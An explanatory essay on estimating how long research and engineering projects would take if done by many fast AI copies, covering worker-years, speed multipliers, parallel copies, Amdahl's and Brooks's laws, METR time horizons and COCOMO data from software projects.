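# How long would research and engineering projects take with AI labour?

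## What goes into an estimate of elapsed time?

Forecasts about advanced AI often claim that once AI systems can do the work of researchers and engineers, projects that would have taken people decades will take years, months or days. Such claims draw on two differences between AI and human workforces. A developer can run many copies of a trained system at once, and each copy may think and write faster than a person. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that could run as millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A forecaster can use figures like these to calculate how much labour is available, and from that, how soon a given project would finish.

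The forecaster Ajeya Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two of starting work. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies trends in AI, cites her view and argues that almost nobody works out whether a year or two is the right figure for any particular technology. It proposes defining the technology concretely, stating some assumptions about the AI workers (how many there are, how fast they run and what equipment they control), and then estimating how long development would take. That estimate starts from a simple division, and most of the disagreement is about the factors the division omits.

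### Work and calendar time

Project planners distinguish between the amount of work a job needs and the calendar time it takes. They measure work in person-hours or, for large projects, in worker-years, a worker-year being the work one person does in a year. Calendar time is the time between the start of the job and its end. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, illustrates the difference in *Best Practice 4*, a chapter of its guide to project schedules. Two painters who each work two eight-hour days on a job do 32 hours of work, and the job lasts two days.

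More workers or faster workers can shorten the calendar time. A 16-hour job, a figure GAO also uses, takes one person two eight-hour days. In theory, doubling either the number of workers or their speed cuts that to one day.

Adding a second worker and doubling one worker's speed have different effects when one part of the job must be finished before another can start. Suppose the 16 hours are eight hours of writing a program and eight hours of testing it, and testing cannot begin until the program is written. A second worker of ordinary speed spends the first day waiting, so the job still takes two days. A double-speed worker writes the program in the morning, tests it in the afternoon and finishes in one day. Forecasters therefore need separate numbers for how many copies of an AI system work at the same time (the parallel copies) and how many times faster one AI worker does a given piece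 of work than one skilled person (the speed multiplier).

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on managing software projects, Brooks (1975) argued against measuring the size of a job in man-months, a smaller unit of the same kind as the worker-year. He wrote that a project's cost varies as the number of people times the number of months, but its progress does not. People and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task among themselves without needing to communicate. Brooks thought this was true of reaping wheat and picking cotton, but not even approximately true of systems programming.

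### The simplest estimate

Suppose, all the same, that a project divides as easily as a wheat field. Then

calendar time = worker-years needed ÷ (parallel copies × speed multiplier)

A project of 10,000 worker-years, with 1,000 copies each working at 5 times human speed, would take two years.

An influential example of this arithmetic is *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, which the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt published in June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Steinhardt extrapolated trends in computing power, data and model speed to a hypothetical language model from 2030. His estimate of the model's labour started from the computing power needed to train it, because an organisation with enough computers to train a model can then use them to run it.

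Steinhardt illustrated the method with GPT-3, an older model. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and producing one token (a word or a piece of one) takes about 3.5 × 10¹¹. The computation used for training could therefore produce roughly 9 × 10¹¹ tokens. Steinhardt put human thought at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, so those tokens represent about 3,400 years of thinking. For the 2030 model, his central projection was 1.8 million years, with a 25th to 75th percentile range of 400,000 to 10 million.

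He then supposed that 1.8 million copies would each do one year of work, at 5 times human speed:

1,800,000 ÷ (1,800,000 × 5) = 0.2 years, or 2.4 months

The number of copies cancels out of this sum. Because Steinhardt gave each copy exactly one year of work, the 2.4 months depend on the speed multiplier and on nothing else. His range for that multiplier ran from 0.5 to 20, which would put the calendar time anywhere between two years and 18 days. The uncertainty about copies affects how much work gets done in that time. It would affect the calendar time too if the project were of a fixed size. A project of 1.8 million worker-years, at the same fivefold speed, would occupy 400,000 copies for about 11 months and 10 million copies for about 13 days. (A developer can also give up some copies to make the rest faster, an exchange that Steinhardt expected to shorten the time a good deal further.)

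When Steinhardt made the forecast, GPT-4 produced text at about the speed he assumed for human thought. He guessed that even the 2030 model would manage only several days' worth of human work before it needed outside correction. He preferred to call the model a "sped-up worker" rather than a sped-up human, because it would be better than people at some tasks and worse at others. He also named the cost of experiments as an obstacle to using such a workforce. He did not predict that any particular project would finish in 2.4 months, so that figure is best read as a statement about the supply of labour.

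### Which kind of year?

A worker-year can mean a year of working hours or a full calendar year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How To Compute Your Firm's Incidence Rate for Safety Management* uses the usual convention for people of 2,000 hours per full-time employee (40 hours a week for 50 weeks). A calendar year has 8,760 hours, more than four times as many. Software can work nights and weekends, and Steinhardt's worker-years are calendar years, since he divided a stock of tokens by a rate of thought that assumes no breaks.

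Rose Hadshar (2024), in *How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, estimated how many people it would take to match an AI workforce that does 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months, or 73 days. That is about 25,000 years of work every day, counting a year as 24 hours a day for 365 days. A person who works 8 hours a day, 5 days a week, 50 weeks a year averages about five and a half hours per calendar day, so matching the AI workforce would take around 40 million people. Hadshar compared this with the world's roughly 30 million software engineers and Germany's labour force of about 44 million.

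If the 1.8 million years had been ordinary working years of 2,000 hours, nine million people would have been enough. Conversely, if human planners estimated that a project would take 1.8 million worker-years, they would almost certainly mean years of 2,000 hours, and Steinhardt's workforce, running day and night, would finish it in about 17 days instead of 2.4 months. An estimate that does not state how many hours are in a year can be wrong by a factor of 4.4 for this reason alone.

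Even 2,000 hours overstates people's productive time. GAO estimates that meetings, e-mail and conversation leave only about 60 to 80 percent of an eight-hour day for productive work. Adjusting for this would raise Hadshar's 40 million to roughly 50 to 67 million, though a fair comparison would also subtract the hours that AI copies lose to dead ends and to waiting for other software.

An estimate can also be too short because it counts round-the-clock work twice. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, but a footnote explains that this figure already includes a factor of 3 for working around the clock. Without that factor, the multiplier is about 17, part of which comes from better coordination and from giving easy tasks to weaker, faster models. A forecaster who used the multiplier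 of 50 and also converted from 2,000-hour working years to 8,760-hour calendar years would get an estimate several times too short.

It is just as easy to leave speed out of the calculation. Steinhardt's post also contains the well-known figure that the copies could do 2,500 years of learning in a day. Hadshar traced this figure to one million copies each learning for one day at human speed. Including Steinhardt's own fivefold speed multiplier would have raised it to about 13,500 years.

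### How far the division can go

A forecaster can enter enormous numbers into the formula. The economist Robin Hanson rejected an extreme example while defending a book about brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Some readers thought that emulated researchers would build other kinds of human-level AI almost at once. By his account, they reasoned that AI research has so far had about a thousand researchers of average quality and needs another three centuries at that pace. They then imagined replacing those researchers with a million emulations of top researchers, each 100 times as productive as the average and running at a million times human speed. That would multiply the labour by 100 billion and cut the three centuries to a tenth of a second.

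The multiplication is correct, but Hanson objects to its inputs and to the conclusions people draw from it. He argues that an emulation running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so this research team would cost as much as a trillion emulations at human speed, and an economy that could afford it would already have grown a great deal. He also doubts the factor of 100 for quality. Some researchers have published far more than others, but nobody can identify them that well in advance, and copies of them working in other areas would not have the same advantage. Research also has diminishing returns. Where economists have measured it, Hanson writes, progress looks more like the square root of the number of researchers, and most useful innovation does not come from formal research. Finally, he argues that the same cheap labour would speed up most other fields too. This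 matters for his question of whether AI research would race ahead of the rest of the economy, but less for how long a single project would take.

Even if the square root applied to the whole hundred-billionfold increase, the three centuries would shrink to about eight hours, which is hardly more believable than a tenth of a second. Diminishing returns of that size are therefore not enough to support the argument, which depends more on the cost of the workforce and on whatever progress needs besides researchers. Hanson's expectation that ordinary AI methods would need centuries to reach human level looks much less plausible now, but his case against the multiplication does not depend on it.

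AI researchers also expect a much smaller speed-up than simple division implies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and that each copy thought 30 times as fast as a human, a 900-fold increase in labour. Dividing ten years of progress by 900 gives four days. The researchers guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, so ten years of progress would take between six months and five years. The sample was very small and came from the interviewers' own professional contacts, and the researchers stressed how unsure they were, but the gap between four days and six months is too large for sampling to explain.

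### What the division leaves out

Much of that gap comes from scarce inputs other than labour. Most of Forethought's interviewees said the main constraint was the computing power and time needed to run experiments. In their scenario, the AI workers ran on separate computers, and the computing power available for experiments grew only at its usual rate. A laboratory with 900 times the labour but the same computers can choose its experiments better and waste fewer of them, but it is an open question how much time this would save. In other fields, the scarce input may be data or materials.

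The order of the steps also limits how quickly a project can finish. Every project has a critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Once each step on that path has all the workers it can use, adding more AI copies does not shorten it. It is hard to say how much of a research project lies on the critical path. Tom Davidson, who models the pace of AI progress, commented under Hadshar's post that serial thinking time might limit learning. Hadshar replied that she had heard this about some mathematics problems but had little sense of how strong the limit would be.

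Workers also have to divide the job, keep one another informed and fit the results together. The formula has no term for the time this takes, and GAO warns that a complex activity may take longer when more people join it. That warning concerns human teams of ordinary size, and experience with human projects cannot settle whether a million copies of one AI system would lose more time to coordination than people do, or much less.

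Finally, some physical processes involve a fixed waiting time, which faster or more numerous workers cannot shorten with the methods at hand. GAO gives the example of a satellite test in a vacuum chamber, which lasts the same number of days however many engineers watch it. Concrete also has to cure, and cells have to grow. Amodei attaches a similar caveat to his own figures, saying that the response time of the physical world may hold the fast copies back. Fixed waiting time sets a minimum for any estimate. A project with a six-month test will take at least six months, even where the division gives 2.4 months.

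## How fast can AI systems work, and how many can run at once?

Steinhardt's speed multiplier is the speed at which a model writes divided by the speed at which a person thinks. For people, he uses a published estimate of the rate of inner speech, 380 words (about 500 tokens) a minute. His benchmarks timed models as they counted up from 1. GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute in April 2023, so its multiplier was about 1.

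By late 2026, the standard versions of leading models had reached the multiplier of 5 that he expected in 2030. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, in *GPT-6 Astra*, measured OpenAI's model of that name at 45 to 49 tokens a second, or 5.4 to 5.9 times the human rate. OpenAI released that model in September and has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 62 tokens a second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, a multiplier of about 7.5.

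The human rate is much less certain than the machine rate. The figure of 380 words a minute counts thoughts as they occur, in fragments. Expanding the fragments into full sentences gives about 4,200 words a minute, according to the research Steinhardt drew on, and by that standard GPT-6 Astra generates words at half the speed of human thought. It is about 35 times faster than a fast typist, who writes perhaps one word a second. Steinhardt also pointed out that models tend to be wordy, so each of their words conveys less than a person's, but that some of what they write, such as code, would take a person much longer than prose.

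### Faster modes and special chips

Developers sell faster versions of their models at a higher price. OpenAI's *Fast mode* documentation advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed. For GPT-6 Astra in this mode, Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a median of 84 tokens a second on live traffic. That is 10 times the human rate, but only about 1.8 times the standard speed that Artificial Analysis measured. Fast mode doubles the price, to $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page also advertises up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. Anthropic's premium was higher in February 2026, when it charged six times the normal price for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster (Willison, 2026).

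Chips designed for running models can generate text much faster. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens a second, which is 14 times the model's standard speed and 90 times the human rate. Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) says this does not reduce the quality of the output. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reported that Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, ran on Cerebras chips at 981 tokens a second, or 118 times the human rate. Most AI models run on GPUs, which have also become faster. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that GPT-6 Astra runs at up to 8 times its standard speed on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, or about 45 times the human rate.

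Running a large workforce at these speeds would be hard today. OpenAI first offered the Sol service to a small group of customers and made wider access depend on capacity. Even for the slower Fast mode, OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ* advises against running large data-processing jobs and warns that some requests may drop back to standard speed if a customer's traffic grows too quickly. OpenAI does not sell its highest advertised speed together with the largest possible number of copies, so a forecast that multiplies the two would overstate what customers can buy today.

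### Text speed and finished work

The speed at which an AI system writes text is a poor guide to how quickly it finishes a task. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, which control how much it reasons before it answers, and it writes at nearly the same rate at all five. But the average task in Artificial Analysis's test suite took it 3.1 minutes at the lowest level and 19.2 minutes at the highest, where it wrote about five times as many tokens. The extra reasoning raised its score from 43 to 57.

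A model can also finish a task sooner despite writing more slowly. Using simulated delays, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement estimates that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, while GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75. Astra also scored higher. OpenAI's Ultrafast figures imply that Sol's standard speed is about 54 tokens a second, slightly faster than Astra's, so Astra presumably saved time by taking fewer or shorter steps.

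Agents, which are models that work in steps and use other software, also spend time waiting. An agent writes some code, waits for it to run, then reads the result and decides what to do next. Faster text generation shortens the time between uses of a tool, as Harris notes, but it does not make the tools faster. If an agent spends half its time writing and half waiting for programs to run, writing 8 times faster makes the whole job only 1.8 times faster. OpenAI's researchers often launched a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning. OpenAI says that with Ultrafast they can fit several rounds into a working day. It gives no exact number, but this is probably well short of a fourteenfold gain.

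Failed attempts take time too. If a system succeeds half the time, and its failures are random and immediately detectable, then a job takes two attempts on average and the multiplier halves. The system has no useful multiplier on tasks it always fails, but the share of such tasks is shrinking quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, compared with 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, which came out about two months earlier.

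Working round the clock makes up for some of these losses. A copy of GPT-6 Astra that wrote without a break at 5.6 times the human rate would produce about 25 working years' worth of text (at 2,000 hours each) in a calendar year. The factor of 3 that Greenblatt and Lifland use is the ratio of 24 hours to an eight-hour day, so it leaves out the time gained by working through weekends and holidays. Both calculations assume that the agent never has to wait until morning for a person to answer a question or approve a step.

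### Which work does the multiplier apply to?

A multiplier is useful only for work the system can complete, and long tasks are harder to complete than short ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures this with time horizons. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To measure task length, METR timed people with relevant expertise.

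The hours in a time horizon are therefore human hours. AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes. If the model worked 10 times as fast as a human, it would finish a task that takes a human that long in about half an hour.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons on its tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months.

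Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half working days, close to the several days that Steinhardt guessed for 2030. A worker-year of 2,000 hours contains 74 tasks of that length, and a project of 10,000 worker-years contains about 740,000. A person or another AI system has to cut the project into pieces that small, check the results and join them, and the speed multiplier doesn't measure how long this takes. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pieces could be as long as a full worker-year in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

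The kind of work matters as well as its length. METR found that on coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, and that they are improving on tasks that are hard to score. But the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, where an owner can discard failures and try again. There is less reason to apply the same multiplier to research whose mistakes show up months later.

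### How many copies can run at once?

The number of copies of an AI worker that can run at once equals the computing power available for running them divided by the amount each copy needs.

Running many copies is usually cheaper than making one copy faster, because a language model has to finish each token before it can start the next. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay written when the H100 was NVIDIA's newest AI chip, explains how this limited speed. A typical model had about 100 layers, each with at least two large multiplications that had to happen in order. A multiplication that made good use of the chip took at least 100 microseconds, so one token took about 20 milliseconds and the model could write no more than 50 tokens a second. In the same 20 milliseconds, though, the chips could also produce tokens for many other copies. Hardware has since passed that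 limit, and one service writes 750 tokens a second, or one every 1.3 milliseconds.

Steinhardt's figure of 1.8 million years of thinking at human speed, which he derived from the computation needed for training, measures total work. How many copies can run at once depends on how quickly the developer's hardware completed the training. If training took 1.2 years, the longest he considered, the same hardware could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, or 300,000 at 5 times human speed. Running 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed would take six times as much hardware, enough to have finished the training in 2.4 months.

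Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI company that has the equivalent of 10 million H100 chips and uses 2 million of them to run AI researchers. They assume that one researcher working at human speed needs a fifth of a chip, so the company could run 10 million researchers at that speed. Alternatively, it could give each researcher ten chips and run 200,000 of them at 50 times human speed.

Prices can also be used to estimate how many copies could run at once. At its highest effort level, GPT-6 Astra cost Artificial Analysis $6.24 per task, and the average task took 19.2 minutes, or about $19.50 an hour. At that rate, $1 billion a year would pay for about 5,900 copies running continuously. A developer running its own model would not have to pay the list price, so it could afford more copies.

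### Exchanging copies for speed

An owner can also give up some copies to make the others faster. Under Steinhardt's rule, one copy running k² times faster replaces k³ ordinary copies, so total output falls k-fold. Engineers get the extra speed by splitting each multiplication into blocks and giving each block to a different chip. Each chip then has less to compute for each token, but spends a larger share of its time reading from memory and exchanging results. Steinhardt calculated that GPT-3's largest multiplications could be spread over 576 chips, or 72 machines. In principle, that would make the model 72 times faster than it is on one machine, but he estimated about 30 times after allowing for overheads.

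Take his 2030 workforce of 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed, and let k be 5. Each remaining copy becomes 25 times faster, which brings it to 125 times human speed, and the number of copies falls by a factor of 125, to 14,400. Multiplying copies by speed gives the total output, in human-speed workers:

before: 1,800,000 × 5 = 9,000,000

after: 14,400 × 125 = 1,800,000

Output falls fivefold, as the rule says it should.

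Steinhardt's post gives a different answer, of 360,000 copies at 125 times human speed, each doing a year's work in three days. Those copies would have the output of 45 million human-speed workers, five times as much as before the exchange, although under the rule output should fall. He states the rule correctly in the appendix, where a 25-fold gain in speed cuts throughput (the combined output of all the copies) to a fifth. In his example he divided the number of copies by five instead. The figure of 360,000 is right as the number of years of human-speed work the faster workforce would do in 2.4 months. In three days it would do only 14,400 years' worth. Anyone who takes 360,000 as the number of copies will overestimate the workforce 25-fold.

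Prices give a rough check on the rule. If output falls k-fold, each token should cost k times as much to produce, so under the rule a 2.5-fold gain in speed should raise the price about 1.6 times. The actual increase was sixfold in February 2026 and twofold by November. Customers have therefore paid more for speed than the rule implies, though this does not refute it, because prices also reflect demand and competition. For customers who can wait, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* developer page lists the slower Batch and Flex services at half price.

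Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge that their figures leave out the total output lost when copies run faster. In their example, 10 million copies at human speed produce as much as 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed. Under Steinhardt's rule, running the 10 million copies 50 times faster would reduce their number to about 28,000.

### Comparing published assumptions

Forecasters use "speed multiplier" to mean different things. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses the scenario from Forethought's interviews, in which 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed replace each researcher. The table compares this scenario with the other two sets of assumptions.

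| Source | Parallel copies | Speed multiplier | What the multiplier includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 1.8 million | 5 (range 0.5 to 20) | Text speed relative to the rate of human thought |
| Greenblatt and Lifland | 200,000 | 50 | Thinking speed, a factor of 3 for round-the-clock work, better coordination, and the use of weaker, faster models for easy tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden | 30 per human researcher | 30 | Whatever affects the pace of AI progress, by definition |

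Steinhardt's figure of 5 doesn't account for failures, waiting, or the gain from working nights and weekends. Multiplying it by Greenblatt and Lifland's factor of 3 gives 15, so the gap with 50 is closer to threefold than tenfold. Their figures for copies and speed are close to those in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. They also assume that every copy is as good as the world's 100 best researchers and engineers, an advantage that neither number includes.

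Davidson and Houlden recognise that AI systems will have different strengths and weaknesses from people, so they define their scenario by its effect. The AI speeds up progress as much as 30 copies per researcher would if each thought 30 times as fast as a person. A system could meet that definition with fewer, better workers or with more, slower ones, so the 30-fold speed is not an estimate of how fast a model thinks. The definition already covers night work and failed attempts, so a forecaster should not adjust the speed for either. They also chose the 900-fold increase in labour, after considering definitions that ranged from a 10-fold increase to a 100,000-fold one. For a company with 1,000 researchers, a 900-fold increase means 30,000 copies with the output of 900,000 people, compared with 9 million for Steinhardt's workforce and 10 million for Greenblatt and Lifland's.

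## Why do extra workers not shorten a project in proportion?

A thousand workers at human speed would finish most projects later than one worker a thousand times faster, because they lose time waiting, communicating, duplicating work, training and fitting the parts together. Some of these losses should be much smaller for copies of one AI system than for people, but others may be larger.

### Steps that must follow one another

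The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) gave the best-known argument that sequential work limits speed, while arguing for single fast processors over machines that combine many. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to have to be done in sequence. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve that overhead but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Adding processors could therefore make a computer at most five to seven times faster. He concluded that effort put into parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

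Amdahl's paper contains no equation, but engineers now write Amdahl's law as

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

where N is the number of workers and s is the share of the work that they cannot divide. Take a job of 1,000 hours in which 100 hours are a chain of steps, each depending on the last, so that s is 0.1. Ten workers need 100 hours for the chain and 90 for the rest, which makes them 5.3 times faster than one worker. A hundred workers need 109 hours, a thousand need 100.9, and no number of workers can finish in less than 100. One worker with a speed multiplier of 10 also takes 100 hours, because the multiplier shortens the chain as well as the rest. A hundred workers with that multiplier take 10.9 hours.

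*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) applies the law to Amodei's forecast that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. If a tenth of scientific work is a chain of insights that must come one after another, unlimited help with the rest makes science ten times faster, and the century takes ten years. The tenth is illustrative, and the limit holds only if the insights come at human speed. Liang accepts that an AI system thinking 100 times faster than a person could produce a year's worth of them in a few days. At that rate, ten years' worth would take about five weeks, and experiments would probably take up most of the remaining time.

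Planners list a project's tasks and look for the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order, because few projects consist of just one such chain and work that can be split freely among workers. In the small software project below, the longest chain follows a rule of thumb from *The Mythical Man-Month*, in which Brooks gave a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the whole system.

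| Task | Weeks for one worker | Must wait for |
|---|---|---|
| A. Plan the program | 8 | nothing |
| B. Write module 1 | 4 | A |
| C. Write module 2 | 3 | A |
| D. Test module 1 | 6 | B |
| E. Test module 2 | 5 | C |
| F. Join the modules and test the whole | 6 | D and E |

One worker needs 32 weeks, the sum of all the tasks. Two workers can take a module each and finish in 24 weeks, which is the length of the critical path A–B–D–F. If only one worker can work on each task, a third worker has nothing to do, and neither has a thousandth. But two workers with a speed multiplier of 10 finish in 2.4 weeks. (If two weeks of the final test were a fixed run on a machine, they would need 4.2.)

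Splitting the tasks more finely helps up to a point. If two programmers could write module 1 in two weeks, the path through it would shrink to 22 weeks. The path through module 2 is also 22 weeks long, so the planner would then have to shorten both paths to finish the project any sooner. With Brooks's proportions, the project would take 20 weeks even if coding took no time.

The work itself determines the order of the steps, so that order should slow AI copies about as much as it slows people. Cheap copies do make it easier to start a step early by guessing the result of the one before. While a planner is still choosing between three designs, three groups of copies could each start building one, and two of the builds would be discarded later. The economist F. M. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, lists this kind of overlap among the ways to finish sooner at a higher cost.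 It works best when there are few choices to guess, since ten successive choices between three options have 59,049 possible outcomes.

### Communication and the best size of team

Brooks also counted the pairs of workers who might need to coordinate. A team of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 workers make 3 pairs, 10 make 45 and 1,000 make 499,500. He argued that in software, the effort of communicating soon outweighs the time saved by dividing the work, and adding people then lengthens the schedule.

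Different pairs can talk at the same time, so the delay grows more slowly than the number of pairs. Each worker has n − 1 colleagues. If coordinating with each one takes c units of time, communication adds roughly cn to the schedule. A project with W units of work then takes

T = W/n + cn

The first term falls as the team grows, and the second rises. The shortest time comes where the two changes cancel, which is where the derivative is zero:

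−W/n² + c = 0, so n = √(W/c)

With a team of that size, each term equals √(Wc), so the shortest time is 2√(Wc).

If W is 5,000 and c is 0.5, the fastest team has 100 workers and finishes in 100 time units, half of them spent on communication. Teams of 50 and of 200 both take 125 units, and a team of 1,000 takes 505. The shortest time grows with the square root of W, so if each project has its fastest team, one that is four times as large needs twice as many workers and takes twice as long.

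If workers both work and communicate 10 times faster, the best team size stays at 100 workers and the project takes 10 units of time. If only the work gets faster, the best team size falls to about 32 workers and the project still takes about 32 units.

Liang uses a similar equation for teams of people who each direct AI agents. Better agents leave less work for the people, which reduces W. They also produce more output for the team to join together, which increases c. Both changes make the best team smaller, as Liang's four cases show:

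| Output per person, compared with no AI | Human work left | Coordination cost per member | Best team | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 5,000 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 2× | 2,500 | 0.7 | 60 | 84 |
| 5× | 1,000 | 1.0 | 32 | 63 |
| 10× | 500 | 1.5 | 18 | 55 |

Tenfold AI makes this project only 1.8 times faster. Liang chose the overhead to illustrate the mechanism and did not measure it. The case without AI includes no time for joining people's output, and adding it at the same rate would raise the total from 100 to 110. In the model, people specify and check the work, so it does not give the best number of AI copies for a project that runs without people.

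The square-root rule also assumes that every worker communicates with every other. The mathematician John D. Cook doubts this, since communication in a real project follows neither a simple organisation chart nor a network linking everybody. He suspects that projects lose more time to the extra work people make for one another, which better communication would not remove.

The pattern of communication matters most for very large teams. If a team works in layers, and each tenfold increase in size adds one layer and 25 units of delay, a team of 100 still loses 50 units of time to communication. For 5,000 units of work, the best layered team has about 460 workers and takes 77 units of time, modestly less than the 100 needed by a team in which everyone deals with everyone. For 5 million units of work, the layered team needs about 152 units of time, while the other needs at least 3,162. Layers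 work only if each group can do its job without knowing much about what the others are doing.

Copies of an AI should need less time to communicate than people do, because they read and write quickly, use words in the same way and don't have to schedule meetings around each other. But copies that work faster also produce more for their colleagues to read.

### Duplicated work

Workers who choose their own tasks sometimes choose the same one. Scherer simulated research as throwing darts at random at a board with 100 cells, each standing for a product and its profit. When he threw 100 darts, about 36 on average hit a cell that another dart had already hit, so 100 projects produced only about 64 different products. A thousand darts would hit nearly every cell, but at least 900 of them would be duplicates.

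Scherer assumed that the throws were independent. He noted that an organisation which favours certain technical approaches would get more duplicates, and copies of one AI model are an extreme case. They start with the same knowledge, so they are likely to rank the options in a similar order and try the same ones first. A shared list that assigns each option to one copy would prevent most of the duplication with little effort. It would help less in early research, where much of the work is thinking of options.

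### Newcomers to a late project

The training needed grows in proportion to the number of newcomers, because each has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan. It also takes time from the people who already know the project. Brooks illustrated this with a job of 12 man-months that three people were supposed to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one, which leaves two months for the remaining 9 man-months of work, so the manager adds two people.

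One of the three experienced workers spends the third month training the two new ones. The other two experienced workers do 2 man-months of work, which leaves 7 man-months for five people in the last month. The team also has to redivide the job into five parts, which wastes some finished work and lengthens the final testing. Brooks concluded that the product would be as late as if nobody had joined. He summed this up as Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted this was an outrageous oversimplification.

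The effect of adding people depends on how much work is left. With 36 man-months remaining instead of 9, the original three people would need another 12 months. A team of five would finish in 7.8 months, including the same month of training but not counting the time lost in dividing the job again.

Training also limits how quickly a project can grow. O'Reilly's *Notes and References*, the endnotes to Brooks's book, cites an estimate by V. A. Vyssotsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories that a large project can expand its staff by 30 percent a year. At that rate, growing from 10 people to 1,000 would take between 17 and 18 years.

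This loss should be far smaller for AI. If the two newcomers in Brooks's example were copies of a worker who already knew the project, all five could start on the remaining 9 man-months immediately and finish in 1.8 months, just within the deadline. They would still have to redivide the job and do the extra testing. A fresh copy of the original model would be trained in the technology but would lack what the team had learned since the project started. It would have to read the project's records, but thousands of copies could read them at the same time without taking up a teacher's time.

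### Joining the parts

Parts that work separately may not work together, so a large project needs extra effort to integrate them. In COCOMO II, a widely used formula for estimating software projects, effort rises faster than the size of the program. The formula gives 587 person-months for an average program of 100,000 lines, but ten separate programs of 10,000 lines would take 415 in total. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) therefore tells estimators to add up the sizes of a program's modules before applying the formula, because adding separate estimates would leave out the effort of integration.

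Errors also accumulate as the number of parts grows. Liang gives the example of a process with 100 steps, each of which succeeds 99 percent of the time, so that the whole process succeeds only 37 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to 100 independent parts that must all be right, and with 1,000 parts the chance is about 0.004 percent. A manager who cuts a project into smaller pieces to employ more copies therefore creates more places where it can fail and more need for checking.

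Because copies of one model have the same knowledge, they probably make similar assumptions about how the parts should fit together, so their work may need less adjustment than the work of strangers. But a copy that checks another copy's work may overlook a mistake because it would have made the same one. Tests that run the finished program avoid part of this problem, unless the copies built the same mistake into the tests.

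### What software projects show

Data from past projects combine all these losses. The USC Center for Software Engineering fitted COCOMO II to 161 projects. For an average large project, the formulas are

effort in person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.15

calendar time in months = 3.67 × (effort in person-months)^0.328

A person-month is 152 working hours. A program of 100,000 lines takes 587 person-months of work, which an average staff of 20 completes in about 30 months. If extra workers shortened the project in proportion, 587 people could finish it in one month. According to the second formula, a project with ten times the effort takes about 2.1 times as long.

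The estimation company QSM found a similar pattern in its database. QSM's *impossible region revisited* reports that the duration of projects from this century is 2.0 times the cube root of their effort in person-months. Earlier estimates of the multiplier were 2.15 in 1978 and 2.5 in 1981. These regressions describe how managers have staffed their projects, so they do not rule out that larger teams could have finished sooner.

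Evidence on compressed schedules is more relevant to that question. In COCOMO II, finishing in 85 percent of the normal time takes 14 percent more effort, and finishing in 75 percent takes 43 percent more. On the 75 percent schedule, the 100,000-line program would take about 22 months and 839 person-months, with an average staff of 38. Almost doubling the staff makes the project only a third faster, which corresponds to a parallel exponent of about 0.45. The scale stops at 75 percent, so it doesn't cover finishing in half the time.

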